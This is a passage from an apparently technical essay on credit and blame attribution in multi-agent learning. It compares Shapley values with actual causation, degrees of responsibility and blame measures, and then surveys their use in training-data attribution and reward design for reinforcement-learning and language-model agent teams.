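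Training a new policy for every set of features also causes a problem, because an agent that has never had access to the distance may learn a different strategy, perhaps a good one. A feature's credit then depends on how well other agents could learn to manage without it, which may have little to do with how this agent used it. That is the right comparison for a designer deciding which sensors to install before training, but not for studying a sensor failure in an agent that is already trained.

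Shi and Liu report that the method quantifies the differences between decisions in GridWorld, FrozenLake and Taxi, three small standard test problems. These results show that one can calculate contrastive values, but they leave open the problem of ties and the effect of retraining.

### How one agent's action changes another's choice

In a team, B's choice may also depend on what A has just done. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) measures this influence with Intended Cooperation Values. The players are again agents, but the values are based on how their teammates' policies change, so the method needs no information about rewards.

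The agents choose their actions simultaneously, which makes it hard to separate the actions' effects. The method therefore executes the chosen actions one at a time in a random order. For agent $i$, it works as follows.

1. Take the state just before $i$ moves, in which only the agents earlier in the order have moved.
2. Carry out $i$'s recorded action and leave everyone else where they are.
3. Compare the policies of the agents still to move, $C$, before and after $i$'s action.
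4. Average the change over the orders and over the steps of the episode.

One version measures how certain the policies are:

$$\nu(C,s) = \sum_{j \in C} \bigl[\log|\mathcal{A}^j| - H(\pi^j(\cdot|s))\bigr]$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}^j|$ is the number of actions available to agent $j$, and $H$ is the entropy of its policy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. Suppose B is equally likely to lift or wait while the door is shut, and 90% likely to lift once A has opened it. B's entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so A's action scores 0.53. The score would be the same if opening the door made B 90% likely to wait.

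Because entropy doesn't show which action an agent prefers, Selmonaj and colleagues also measure agreement. They compare the policies that $i$ and $j$ would follow if both were in $j$'s position, and again if both were in $i$'s position. The score for each comparison is 1 if the policies are identical and 0 if they have no actions in common. This shows whether the agents would behave alike, but behaving alike is not always desirable. For example, a robot that opens doors and a robot that carries parcels should behave differently.

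### Is certainty a sign of help?

Selmonaj and colleagues tested whether changes in certainty could be used in place of changes in the agents' value estimates. In Level-based Foraging, all the agents have to surround the same apple and load it together. Across 500 episodes, the agents tended to increase both the certainty and the value estimates of their teammates. In one example, an agent moved next to an apple, which showed the others where to go.

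The relationship did not hold in Tag, where predators chase prey. When a predator approached, the prey's policy became more certain, presumably because fleeing was the only sensible choice left, but the prey's expected return fell. An increase in certainty can therefore mean either that a teammate has found the right action or that it has no good ones left, and telling which requires knowledge of the task.

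The third environment was Google Research Football, where a strong existing model called TiZero controlled the players. In one match, just before the team scored, teammates made the player with the ball more certain about what to do, while opponents made that player less certain. But averaged over 50 matches, no group had a noticeable effect on the ball player's certainty or value estimate. Selmonaj and colleagues take this as a sign that the player copes well with disturbance. Positive and negative effects may instead have cancelled out in the average, since both occurred in the single match.

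The step-by-step record of a match is more useful than the average for explaining a particular goal in that match. However, the record used one fixed order (opponents, then teammates, then the ball player) instead of averaging over orders, and a different order could have divided the effects differently.

Even the averaged version isn't quite a Shapley value, because it leaves out the orders in which $i$ moves last and has nobody left to influence. Those orders supply the leave-one-out effect. Suppose two robots share one value estimate, and we score the change in that estimate. Each robot's score then comes only from the order in which it moves first. Both robots would get 0 in a game like the heavy crate and 10 in a game like the light box, so the scores don't have to add up to the team's result.

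The intermediate states also make it difficult to explain actual choices with the scores. A and B choose at the same time, so B can't have reacted to A's move in that step. The score describes how B would choose in a state where A had already moved and B hadn't. In games that execute actions in parallel, the method has to construct such states by combining some players' new positions with others' old ones, which may produce a state that could never occur.

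A single term in the average can still be informative about how one recorded action would influence a teammate, if the intermediate state is realistic. But the measurement does not establish intent, despite the word "intended" in its name. A robot that clears a path for B while on its way to its own charger gets the same credit as one whose designers trained it to help.

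## Does a Shapley value measure causation or blame?

Suppose both grips work one morning. A opens the door and B carries the parcel through. C stands next to B and is programmed to lift the parcel if B leaves it on the floor. With whole robots as players, B and C get 1.67 each, because they are interchangeable and the symmetry condition therefore requires equal values. But the manager, who watched B carry the parcel while C did nothing, would probably say that A and B delivered it.

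### Actual causes

The manager is thinking of actual causation, meaning what brought about a result in one particular case. Under the simplest test, the but-for test, an event is a cause if the result would not have happened without it. A's opening the door passes this test, but B's lift fails it because C would have taken over.

In the standard example of this problem, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim is perfect, so the bottle would have shattered even without Suzy's throw. The but-for test therefore doesn't count her throw as a cause.

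Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition that avoids this result by holding some facts fixed during the test. In Halpern's 2015 version, from *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, $X = x$ is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions.

1. $X = x$ and the outcome both occurred.
2. There is a set of other variables $W$ such that, if we hold $W$ at its actual values, some change to $X$ would have prevented the outcome.
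3. No smaller part of $X$ meets the second condition.

Suzy's throw is a cause because, if we hold fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, the bottle stays whole without her throw. Billy's throw is not a cause under this test. As *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) explains, Suzy's rock still hits the bottle if Billy doesn't throw, and holding other facts at their actual values can't change that. In the warehouse, if we hold C's waiting fixed, the delivery fails without B's lift, so the lift is a cause. C's waiting is not a cause, because B would have delivered the parcel whatever C did.

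This works only if the model contains the right variables. If it records only who threw, and the bottle shatters when anyone throws, Suzy and Billy are interchangeable, so Halpern and Pearl added variables for whose rock hit the bottle. The game with whole robots as players resembles the simpler model. Its $v(S)$ depends only on which robots are in the team, so no formula could recover who carried the parcel from $v$.

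When we treat actions as players and hold C's waiting fixed, the Shapley values are 5, 5 and 0, which match the actual causes. When we let C react, they return to 6.67, 1.67 and 1.67. The match therefore comes from holding C's waiting fixed, not from the averaging.

### Degrees of responsibility

Actual causation is all or nothing, but people often think responsibility comes in degrees. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines an event's degree of responsibility as $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other things we would have to change to make the event decisive. An event that isn't a cause has degree 0.

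In an election won by 6 votes to 5, every vote for the winner is decisive, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the result is 11–0, five other voters have to switch before one vote becomes decisive, so each vote has degree 1/6. The Shapley values are 1/6 and 1/11, if we count a missing vote as a vote for the loser. They always add up to 1, the value of the victory, while the degrees add up to 6 in the close election and 11/6 in the other. A degree of responsibility measures how close an event was to being decisive, not its share of the outcome. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure agrees qualitatively with how people allocate responsibility.

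In the warehouse, A's degree of responsibility is 1 and C's is 0. B's is less clear. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy 1/2 because her throw becomes decisive after one change, Billy not throwing. But if we may hold Billy's miss fixed, we don't have to change anything, and her degree is 1. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), the answer depends on which situations the model allows. By the same reasoning, B's degree is 1 if we allow C to ignore a parcel on the floor, contrary to its program, and 1/2 if we have to switch C off first.

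### Blame for a policy

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, define blame as a share of a team's shortfall. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of the joint policy $\pi$. If the agents follow $\pi^b$ and the best joint policy is $\pi^*$, the shortfall is $\Delta = J(\pi^*) - J(\pi^b)$. The members of a coalition $S$ may switch to the best policies available to them while everyone else continues as before:

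$$\Delta_S = \max_{\pi_S} J(\pi_S, \pi^b_{-S}) - J(\pi^b)$$

They compare five ways of turning these improvements into blame. The first two are the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value of $\Delta_S$. The third blames each agent for the amount it could improve the return by itself, $\Delta_{\{i\}}$. They call this method "marginal contribution", but "solo improvement" avoids confusion with the other marginal contributions in Shapley's average. The fourth, max-efficient rationality, assigns as much blame as possible without blaming any group for more than that group could have improved the return. Their own method, average participation, divides each $\Delta_S$ equally among the members of $S$ who matter to at least one coalition, and then averages over all non-empty coalitions.

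| Guaranteed property | Shapley | Banzhaf | Solo improvement | Max-efficient rationality | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total blame never exceeds the shortfall | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Total blame equals the shortfall | Yes | No | No | No | Weaker form |
| No group gets more blame than it could improve | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Equal agents get equal blame | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
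| Agents who never matter get no blame | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Improving one's policy never brings more blame | No | No | Yes | No | Weaker form |

The last property, performance monotonicity, concerns how an agent's blame differs between two of its policies when the other agents keep theirs. It matters if blame leads to penalties, because an agent should not be able to reduce its penalty by performing worse. The Shapley value can violate this property, as a small game shows.

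Two agents each make a single choice of 0, 1 or 2. The team earns nothing if both choose 0. It earns 2 if both choose 2, or if one chooses 2 and the other 0. Every other combination earns 0.9. Suppose first that both agents choose 0, so the team falls 2 short of its maximum. Either agent could have removed this shortfall alone by choosing 2, so each gets a Shapley blame of 1.

Agent 1 then improves its policy by choosing 1, and the team earns 0.9, which reduces the shortfall to 1.1. Agent 2 can no longer improve the result alone, because the team earns 0.9 whatever agent 2 does. Only agent 1 can eliminate the shortfall, so it gets all the blame.

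| Method | Agent 1 before | Agent 1 after | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley or Banzhaf | 1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Solo improvement | 2 | 1.1 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Max-efficient rationality | Anything from 0 to 2 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Average participation | 1 | 0.73 | 2 | 0.73 |

Triantafyllou and colleagues use this game to prove that no method can combine efficiency, symmetry and the null-player condition with performance monotonicity. Efficiency and symmetry require agent 1's blame to be 1 before the change, and efficiency and the null-player condition require it to be 1.1 afterwards. This is a serious problem for using Shapley values as penalties, but less of a problem for using them as explanations, since the whole remaining shortfall does depend on agent 1 after the change.

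The problem also appeared in a simulation where two agents steered one vehicle across a grid, and the second could override the first for a penalty. The researchers trained the second agent with models of its partner that varied in accuracy. Under solo improvement and average participation, the second agent got the least blame when its model was correct. Under the Shapley and Banzhaf values, it could get less blame by acting on a false model.

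A second simulation varied how many of four agents had to cooperate to earn a reward. When any one agent was enough, solo improvement assigned each agent blame for the whole shortfall, for a total of 400%. When at least two agents had to change, solo improvement and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame. The rules of the game imply that the Banzhaf total was then 125% of the shortfall and that the average-participation total was 33%, falling to 7% when all four had to change. The Shapley total was always 100%. Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every purpose, which seems right.

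All these scores concern policies and their average results. If the three robots already follow the best possible policies, the shortfall is zero and nobody gets blame, even on a morning when both grips fail. The method also doesn't consider whether an agent broke a rule. In an example from the same paper, a driver who ignores a stop sign but could have done nothing else to avoid a collision gets less blame than a second driver who could probably have avoided it by speeding.

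(When the assessor has to estimate the agents' policies, the blame can also be wrong. In the simulations, Shapley values from a single best estimate typically blamed agents too much, and more so as uncertainty grew. A more cautious version never blamed an agent too much, but it left more of the shortfall unexplained.)

### Holding an action fixed can mislead

In a 2022 paper, Triantafyllou and colleagues look for the actual causes of an outcome in a single episode. They argue that Halpern's definition of an actual cause sometimes fails when agents respond to one another. For example, a bodyguard suspects a poisoning and puts an antidote into the victim's water. The antidote works only if it is in the same drink as the poison. The assassin sees the bodyguard do this and puts the poison into the wine instead, and the victim dies.

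If we hold fixed that the assassin poisoned the wine, the bodyguard would have saved the victim by putting the antidote in the wine. The definition therefore counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death. But if the bodyguard had done that, the assassin would have poisoned the water instead, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome.

Shapley values have the same problem. Let the two choices be the players, with "antidote in the wine" and "no poison" as the baselines, and let a death count as 1. The result depends on whether we let the assassin react when we replace the bodyguard's choice.

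| Case | Kept actions stay fixed | Later agents may react |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery: B and C | 5 and 0 | 1.67 and 1.67 |
| Poisoning: bodyguard and assassin | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 1 |

Most people would prefer the left column for the delivery and the right column for the poisoning, so neither convention gives the expected answer in both cases.

Under the 2022 definition, a cause comes from a smallest set of actions that would have changed the outcome if they had been set differently. This set may include an action that has to stay as it was because the agent would otherwise have reacted. An action in the set is part of the cause if its agent would have had the same information when it acted as in the real episode. Otherwise, the action is only a circumstance under which the others count as causes.

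To prevent the delivery, B must wait and C must keep waiting. B's lift is a cause because B would have had the same information, whereas C's waiting is a circumstance because C would have seen a parcel on the floor. In the poisoning, changing the assassin's choice alone would save the victim, so the bodyguard's choice is not part of any smallest set.

The same paper corrects an odd feature of degrees of responsibility, which is that having a backup plan can lower an agent's degree. Suppose an assassin poisons a glass and the victim dies. If the assassin had no other plan, the assassin's degree is 1. If the assassin would have tried again after not poisoning the glass, saving the victim takes one more change, and the degree falls to 1/2. Triantafyllou and colleagues leave an agent's own backup actions out of the count of changes, so the degree is 1 in both cases. They also take a weighted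 average over all the causes of the outcome, instead of using only the one that gives the agent the highest degree. A cause in which the agent has no part counts as zero, so an agent involved in more of the causes tends to get a higher degree.

The paper compared the definitions on a card game with two teams of two, using 50 games that the agents' team failed to win for each of five deck sizes. With six cards per player, the agents took 12 actions in a game. In at least half of the games, Halpern's definition counted two or more of these actions as parts of causes although the agents would have had different information. Correcting for such cases, or for causes that weren't minimal, changed the agents' total responsibility by a maximum of 50% to 112%, depending on the method. The choice of definition therefore matters in practice, but these results can't establish which definition is right,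 because the paper counts violations of properties it introduced.

The experiments also assumed that the assessor knows every policy and all the noise in the episode. Even a simple five-round draw had 19 combinations of causes and circumstances. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) replaces the exhaustive search with a sampled tree search, which takes less computation.

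### What the agents knew

An agent can cause harm without deserving blame for it. Chockler and Halpern describe a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. But each marksman has a degree of blame of 1/10, because blame is the expected degree of responsibility given what the agent believed. Like the Shapley value of an average game, a degree of blame can differ from the value for the actual case.

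One can also base blame on what an agent ought to have believed, as with a drunk driver who felt safe. In *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, Naumov (2018) argues that an agent deserves blame only if it knew that it could prevent the outcome and knew how. On this view, a robot that could not have learned that the parcel was still on the floor deserves no blame for leaving it there.

Basing blame on what each agent believed creates a problem in large groups. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen who share a lake where the fish die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects ten others to overfish, and all 100 do. Each is right to think that his own restraint would change almost nothing, so his individual blame is close to zero even though the group destroys the lake.

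Friedenberg and Halpern therefore start with groups. A group is blameworthy to the extent that it could have made the outcome less likely by coordinating, at a reasonable cost. If $\delta$ is the reduction in probability, $c$ the extra cost and $N$ a number that sets how much costs matter, the blame relative to one alternative is

$$\delta \cdot \frac{N - c}{N}$$

The group's blame is the largest such value over all the alternatives open to it. The Shapley value then divides the whole group's blame among its members.

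The table illustrates the result with a committee of seven voting on a bill that needs four votes and fails. The members could have put pressure on one another, and each could have changed her own vote, though this would have had some further downside. The first row describes a member who voted no and believed that the others each had a 60% chance of voting yes, and each later row changes one thing.

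| Situation | Group's blame | Member's blame |
|---|---|---|
| Changing her own vote costs 2,000 | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Changing it costs only 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Pressure works less well | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| Others have a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| She voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

In the third row, the group's blame falls but the member's blame rises slightly, because her own vote matters more when pressure has less effect. The member who voted yes still gets some blame, since she could have pressured the others.

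Mu and Najib assign responsibility based on agents' capabilities instead of their beliefs. In their example, two cars approach an icy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. Braking would have stopped the first car with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.4, and either car stopping would have prevented the crash. Their method gives the first car a responsibility of 0.64 and the second 0.24, because the first had the better chance of preventing the crash. The remaining 0.12 is the chance that they would have crashed even if both had braked.

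These shares average over the state of the ice. If an inspector finds that only the second car could have stopped that day, the same formula gives the second car a share of 1 and the first car 0, which reverses their ranking.

### Fair division or causation?

Shapley shares have advantages when several agents produce an outcome together. They add up to the whole result, are equal for interchangeable agents, and can reveal joint causes that changing one agent at a time would miss. In the 11–0 election, changing any one vote has no effect on the outcome, but each vote still gets a share of 1/11. Weinberg also argues that measuring agents one at a time can be unfair when they interact strongly.

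*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses Shapley values to reward language-model agents. It replays a recorded run up to the first turn of a removed agent, then lets the remaining agents continue with fixed random seeds. The paper presents the resulting shares as fair and without free-riding. Whether C is a free rider in the delivery depends on the purpose of the reward. Giving C the same reward as B is reasonable if the manager wants to reward readiness, just as a town pays its fire brigade on quiet days, but the equal shares are a poor guide to who moved the parcel.

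Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) make a more general form of this objection in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They study Shapley values as explanations of model predictions, and argue that conditions suited to dividing a payoff don't guarantee a good explanation. They particularly criticise the condition about sums of games, because the sum of two games has little meaning, and note that game theorists have criticised it too. If a model multiplies independent inputs that average zero, every input gets the same share, even if one is much larger than the rest. The sepsis study split the interaction between the clinician and the AI equally for a similar reason.

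One of their examples has the same structure as the delivery game. A beetle grows long wings if it is kept at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. Research on explanation suggests that people cite the temperature, which was necessary, even when they know which mutation the beetle had. The Shapley value gives the temperature 2/3 and each mutation 1/6. But the example doesn't favour actual causation either, because Halpern's definition counts both the temperature and the mutation that produced the wings as causes.

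Kumar and colleagues also show that adding a redundant input can change the other inputs' shares. If the warehouse manager buys a fourth robot that could carry the parcel but stays idle, A's Shapley value rises from 6.67 to 7.5 and B's falls from 1.67 to 0.83. B did the same work either way, so the change can't reflect what B caused.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that some irrelevant inputs get a positive value while some relevant ones get zero. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that this happens partly because the average includes sets of inputs that an explanation should ignore. Its conclusion that Shapley explanations are fundamentally flawed is too strong, because the results concern particular ways of defining $v(S)$ and a technical sense of "relevant". Lee and colleagues' counterfactual Shapley values, for example, always give zero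 to a variable that could not have changed the outcome.

Another reply is to give up symmetry. Frye, Feige and Rowat's asymmetric Shapley values, which Kumar and colleagues discuss, average only over orders in which causes join before their effects. In the original delivery game, C waited because B had lifted the parcel, so we keep only the three orders in which B joins before C. The shares become 6.67 for A, 3.33 for B and 0 for C, which is close to what the manager would say.

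But B lifted the parcel because A had opened the door, so A should also join before B. That leaves a single order, and the shares become 0, 10 and 0. Kumar and colleagues regard this sensitivity to causal knowledge as a significant limitation. Some sensitivity is reasonable, since an answer about causes should depend on what caused what, but here adding a true causal fact removes all of A's credit for opening the door.

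## What can Shapley values say about learning?

So far we have divided up what the team achieved while keeping the robots' policies fixed. Researchers also apply Shapley values to the training that produces those policies. Some compute the agents' values at several points during training to see how contributions change. Others treat pieces of training data as the players, to find out which of them shaped the final policy. Still others use Shapley values as rewards, hoping that agents will learn faster from them. Even if an agent learns quickly from such rewards, we may still not know why its policy changed.

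### Contributions during training

Heuillet and colleagues estimated each agent's Shapley value every 1,000 training episodes in Harvest, the apple-picking game with six agents, using M = 500 and "do nothing" as the baseline. They also computed three measures of how the group was doing. Efficiency is the team's total reward per time step. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' individual rewards, so it is 1 when everyone earns the same. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards.

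The mean of the six Shapley values rose and fell with efficiency, and Heuillet and colleagues conclude that the mean explains efficiency. However, the efficiency condition guarantees this result:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \phi_i(v) = \frac{v(N) - v(\emptyset)}{n}$$

A team that stands still picks no apples, so $v(\emptyset)$ is about zero and the mean is simply one sixth of the team's reward. Anyone could get it by running the full team and dividing by six. (The paper says that the mean and the efficiency measure are equal in expectation, but by its own definitions they are only proportional, since one divides the reward by the number of agents and the other by the number of time steps.)

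The comparison is still a useful check on the sampling. The two curves differed slightly in places, for example at episode 4,000, and the paper attributes this to chance and the choice of M. If the mean of six independent estimates is visibly off, a single agent's estimate will typically be off by about 2.4 times as much. Small movements in the individual curves may therefore be sampling error.

The individual values contain information that the mean leaves out. At episode 2,000, equality fell a little while efficiency and the mean Shapley value did not, and agent 3 had a lower Shapley value than the others. Heuillet and colleagues suggest that agent 3 caused the fall in equality by contributing little. This is possible, but equality depends on who collects the apples, while the Shapley value depends on what the team gains from an agent's presence. A greedy agent that strips trees the others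 would have used can earn a lot and add little. So we can't tell from a low Shapley value whether agent 3 was earning too little or too much.

Calculating equality requires the individual rewards, so anyone who can do it can look up agent 3's reward directly. Shapley values are more useful when the environment provides only a shared team reward, which is the advantage the paper stresses. The values showed no connection with sustainability, because $v(S)$ was the total reward regardless of when the agents collected it.

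### An agent's value can change while its policy stays the same

Suppose that A can open the door from the start, B learns to carry the parcel in the first week of training, and C learns to carry it in the second.

| Stage of training | Team's return | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After week 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| After week 2 | 10 | 6.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

In the second week, B's value falls by two thirds and A's rises by a third, although only C has learned anything. An engineer who saw the curves might look for a fault in B's training. The curves show how the agents' contributions changed, but they don't identify the cause.

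We could learn more by testing teams that mix old and new policies. Let $v(S)$ be the return when the agents in $S$ use their new policies and the others use their old ones. For the two weeks together, the Shapley values are 0 for A and 5 each for B and C, because training either carrier would have been enough for the full gain. For the second week alone, all three values are 0, because C's training didn't raise the return of a team in which B was already trained. These values show whose change of policy raised the return, but not which training experiences changed the policy.

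### Training episodes as players

To apply Shapley values to learning, we have to treat the training experiences as the players. In ordinary machine learning, data Shapley treats each training example as a player and defines $v(S)$ as the performance of a model trained only on the examples in $S$. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, explains that such methods don't carry over directly to reinforcement learning because they assume that removing one example leaves the others unchanged. This is true of a fixed collection of photographs, but a robot's second training episode depends on what the robot learned from the first.

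Suppose A always opens the door, C is away, and B begins by lifting the parcel 10% of the time. After learning from one successful delivery, B always lifts it. B lifted and delivered the parcel in both of its training episodes. Training therefore raised the expected return from 1 to 10, and we want to divide the gain of 9 between the two episodes.

| If B doesn't learn from episode 1 | Episode 1 | Episode 2 |
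|---|---|---|
| Episode 2 stays as recorded | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Episode 2 takes place again with B's untrained policy | 8.55 | 0.45 |

In the first row, either success would have taught B to lift, so the two episodes split the gain, as the robots did with the light box. In the second row, B would probably not have lifted in the second episode if it hadn't learned from the first. Learning from the second episode alone would raise the expected return to only 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, so the first episode gets nearly all the credit.

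Rege calls the first approach replay and the second conditional intervention. Conditional intervention keeps everything before the removed experience unchanged and has the learner collect new data from then on. This gives a clear meaning to removing one episode. But Shapley values also require coalitions that leave out episode 1 and keep episode 2. The meaning of these coalitions is doubtful, because without episode 1, B's second episode would not have been the recorded one. The 0.45 is the value of having a second training session, whatever happens in it.

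The two approaches can even disagree about whether an experience helped or harmed, as Rege proves for a learner that repeatedly chooses between two options. The intuition is that an early failure may look harmful if the later data stay fixed, although the failure was what led the learner to try something better. (The paper tells this story about a reward of zero, but under its update rule a reward of zero leaves the policy unchanged. The signs can still differ there after a reward of 1.)

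Rege also proves that collecting more replays can't fix this problem. Even if we knew the result of replaying every possible continuation, we might not know how changing the learner would change the probability of each one. The recorded data can be enough if the learner affects the future only through its actions, its policy and learning rule are known, and the recorded policy sometimes takes every action that the changed policy would take. We can then reweight the recorded futures by how likely each would have been under the changed policy. In a team, this is harder because the other agents are usually learning too. If B lifts less often, A may learn to stop opening the door, so the calculation needs A's learning rule as well as B's.

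### Influence within one training run

Even with a clear definition, computing Shapley values for training episodes would take enormous computation. A thousand episodes form $2^{1000}$ coalitions, and each needs its own training run. Researchers therefore estimate influence from a single run. In-Run Data Shapley does this for models trained on a fixed source of data. Hu and Wu (2025) began similar work for reinforcement learning in *A Snapshot of Influence*, though without Shapley values. They studied PPO, a common algorithm that alternates between collecting episodes with the current policy and updating the policy on them.

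Their method scores each record in the latest batch by comparing two gradients, which are the directions in which the policy's parameters would have to move to change some quantity fastest. We can see how this relates to Shapley values by looking at a single update. Let $\theta$ be the parameters, $g_x$ the gradient of the training loss on record $x$, $f$ the performance measure, $\eta$ the learning rate and $b$ the size of the batch. If the update uses only the records in $S$, then for a small step

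$$v(S) = f\Bigl(\theta - \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{x \in S} g_x\Bigr) - f(\theta) \approx -\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{x \in S} \langle g_x, \nabla f(\theta)\rangle$$

The right-hand side has one term for each record, so a record adds the same amount to every coalition. Its Shapley value therefore equals its leave-one-out effect. The approximation takes little compute because it ignores interactions between records. For the same reason, it can't show whether the system learned the same thing from two episodes or whether each was useful only together with the other.

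The score also covers only one round of training. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines a leave-one-out effect over many rounds, in which one record is removed from one update and the change is allowed to affect the rest of training. It estimates this effect without retraining, by tracking a small disturbance through the later updates and the data that the changed policy would collect. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, some records looked harmful in the short term but improved the policy several rounds later. Single-round scores also tended to overrate records from late in an episode.

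To test the estimates, Liu and colleagues removed sets of records, retrained with new data, and compared the actual effects with the predicted ones. On two simulated walking tasks, the rank correlations were 0.19 and 0.22, up from 0.06 and 0.14 for a method based only on individual updates. Still, a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the rankings. The estimates can help an engineer throw out bad data, but they are far too weak to establish that a particular episode taught the agent something.

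The filtering method discards the records with the worst estimated influence and retrains on the rest. Across six tasks, it needed on average 42.8% fewer rollouts than standard training to reach the same performance. Surprisingly, the influence estimates were almost as accurate when they left out the effect on later data. But that comparison covered only two consecutive rounds, in which a changed policy has little opportunity to alter its own training, and Liu and colleagues warn that the effect may be larger in other settings.

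### Sampled answers as players

Changing data is not a problem if we look only at one batch the learner has already collected. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that learn to solve problems. A common training method, GRPO, has the model write several answers to a question, gives each a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise, and then encourages the answers that scored above the group's average. A model trained this way tends to settle on a few types of solution. The paper therefore treats the answers as a team and rewards each for what it adds to the range of correct solutions.

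A separate model turns answer $i$ into a vector $\bar z_i$ of length 1, so that similar answers have similar vectors. With $r_i$ as its reward, the value of a set of answers is

$$v(S) = \log\det(I + \eta L_S), \qquad L_{ij} = r_i r_j \langle \bar z_i, \bar z_j\rangle$$

where $\eta$ now sets how strongly the method counts coverage. Wrong answers add nothing. If $m$ correct answers have completely unrelated vectors, their total value is $m\log(1+\eta)$. If their vectors are identical, it is only $\log(1+\eta m)$, and they share it equally:

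$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{m}\log(1 + \eta m)$$

Suppose $\eta = 1$ and there are three correct answers, two identical and the third unrelated to both. The identical answers are together worth log 3 = 1.10, so each has a Shapley value of 0.55. The third has a value of log 2 = 0.69. Removing one of the identical answers would lower the total value by only log 3 − log 2 = 0.41, which is why Chen and colleagues prefer the Shapley value to the leave-one-out effect.

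The method then divides the group's original total reward in proportion to these values. The total here is 3, so the unusual answer gets 1.16 and the identical ones get 0.92 each. Because 0.92 is below the average of 1, training discourages the two identical answers even though both are correct. Leave-one-out effects would give rewards of 1.38 and 0.81. However, GRPO rescales rewards by their spread, which makes the training signal the same for both methods in this example, though the signals differ once the group also contains a wrong answer.

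A model with 4 billion parameters trained with this method averaged 46.9% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.3% for GRPO. It is less clear how much of this gain comes from Shapley's formula, and the rest of the method seems to matter more. When Chen and colleagues replaced the formula with leave-one-out effects, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 48.2%, and the chance of finding a correct answer in 16 tries fell from 66.5% to 64.1%. These figures appear to come from AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, so both differences amount to less than one problem.

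Shapley values measure how much an answer widened the range of solutions in its batch, not how much it changed the model. A wrong answer has a Shapley value of zero, but it still changes the model because its reward is below the group's average, which makes similar answers less likely.

### From Shapley Q-values to SHARP

Using Shapley values to train whole teams is an older idea. *Shapley Q-value* (2020) trains a critic to estimate what an agent's action adds to different coalitions, and trains the agent on the average of these estimates. Heuillet and colleagues note that this work was meant to improve performance, not to provide explanations. *Shapley Counterfactual Credits* (2021) extends comparisons like COMA's from single agents to coalitions. *STAS* (2023) handles tasks where the reward arrives only at the end of an episode. It learns to divide the return among the time steps, then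 divides each step's part among the agents using approximate Shapley values. In all three methods, the shares depend on a neural network's predictions for coalitions, so they can be wrong wherever those predictions are wrong.

SHARP applies the idea to a team of language-model agents, in which a planner hands out subtasks and workers carry them out with tools such as web search. The paper that introduced it, *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), describes its credit as based on Shapley values, but the formula for a worker $m$ in run $\tau$ is

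$$\text{credit}_m = R(\tau) - R(\tau^{\setminus m})$$

where $R$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and $\tau^{\setminus m}$ is the run with that worker's part masked. This is a leave-one-out effect for one run, with no average over coalitions. The method masks the worker but preserves the other agents' interactions, much as a difference reward holds the other agents' actions fixed. The planner's credit is the average of its workers' positive credits, multiplied by a constant.

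In this example, the runs are successful and have two workers, and the constant is 1. The workers are the players in the Shapley calculation, and the planner is always present.

| What the answer needs | SHARP credit of each worker | Shapley value of each worker | SHARP credit of the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either worker's finding | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both findings | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The planner gets the most credit for a plan that needs every worker, and none for a plan with a backup. This could discourage useful redundancy, but the effect is limited because every agent also gets a share of the reward for a correct answer and a separate reward for valid tool calls.

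SHARP did help the agents learn. It averaged 32.6 on four benchmarks of complex questions, compared with 30.8 for MATPO, the best competing method. On one of them, MuSiQue, accuracy was 47.0 without leave-one-out credit, 47.6 when only the planner received it, 48.0 when only the workers did, and 50.8 when both did. So leave-one-out credit can be a useful reward, but these results aren't evidence for Shapley's average, because SHARP doesn't compute it.

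After training, 13.0% of the workers' contributions had positive credit and 4.4% had negative credit, compared with 11.0% and 5.5% before the improvement. More than four fifths had zero credit. *Who Deserves the Reward?* suggests that much of this work may be redundant or neutral. But a worker also gets zero credit when it duplicates another, as with the light box, or when a run had two faults and removing one didn't make the run succeed.

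### Does counterfactual credit speed up learning?

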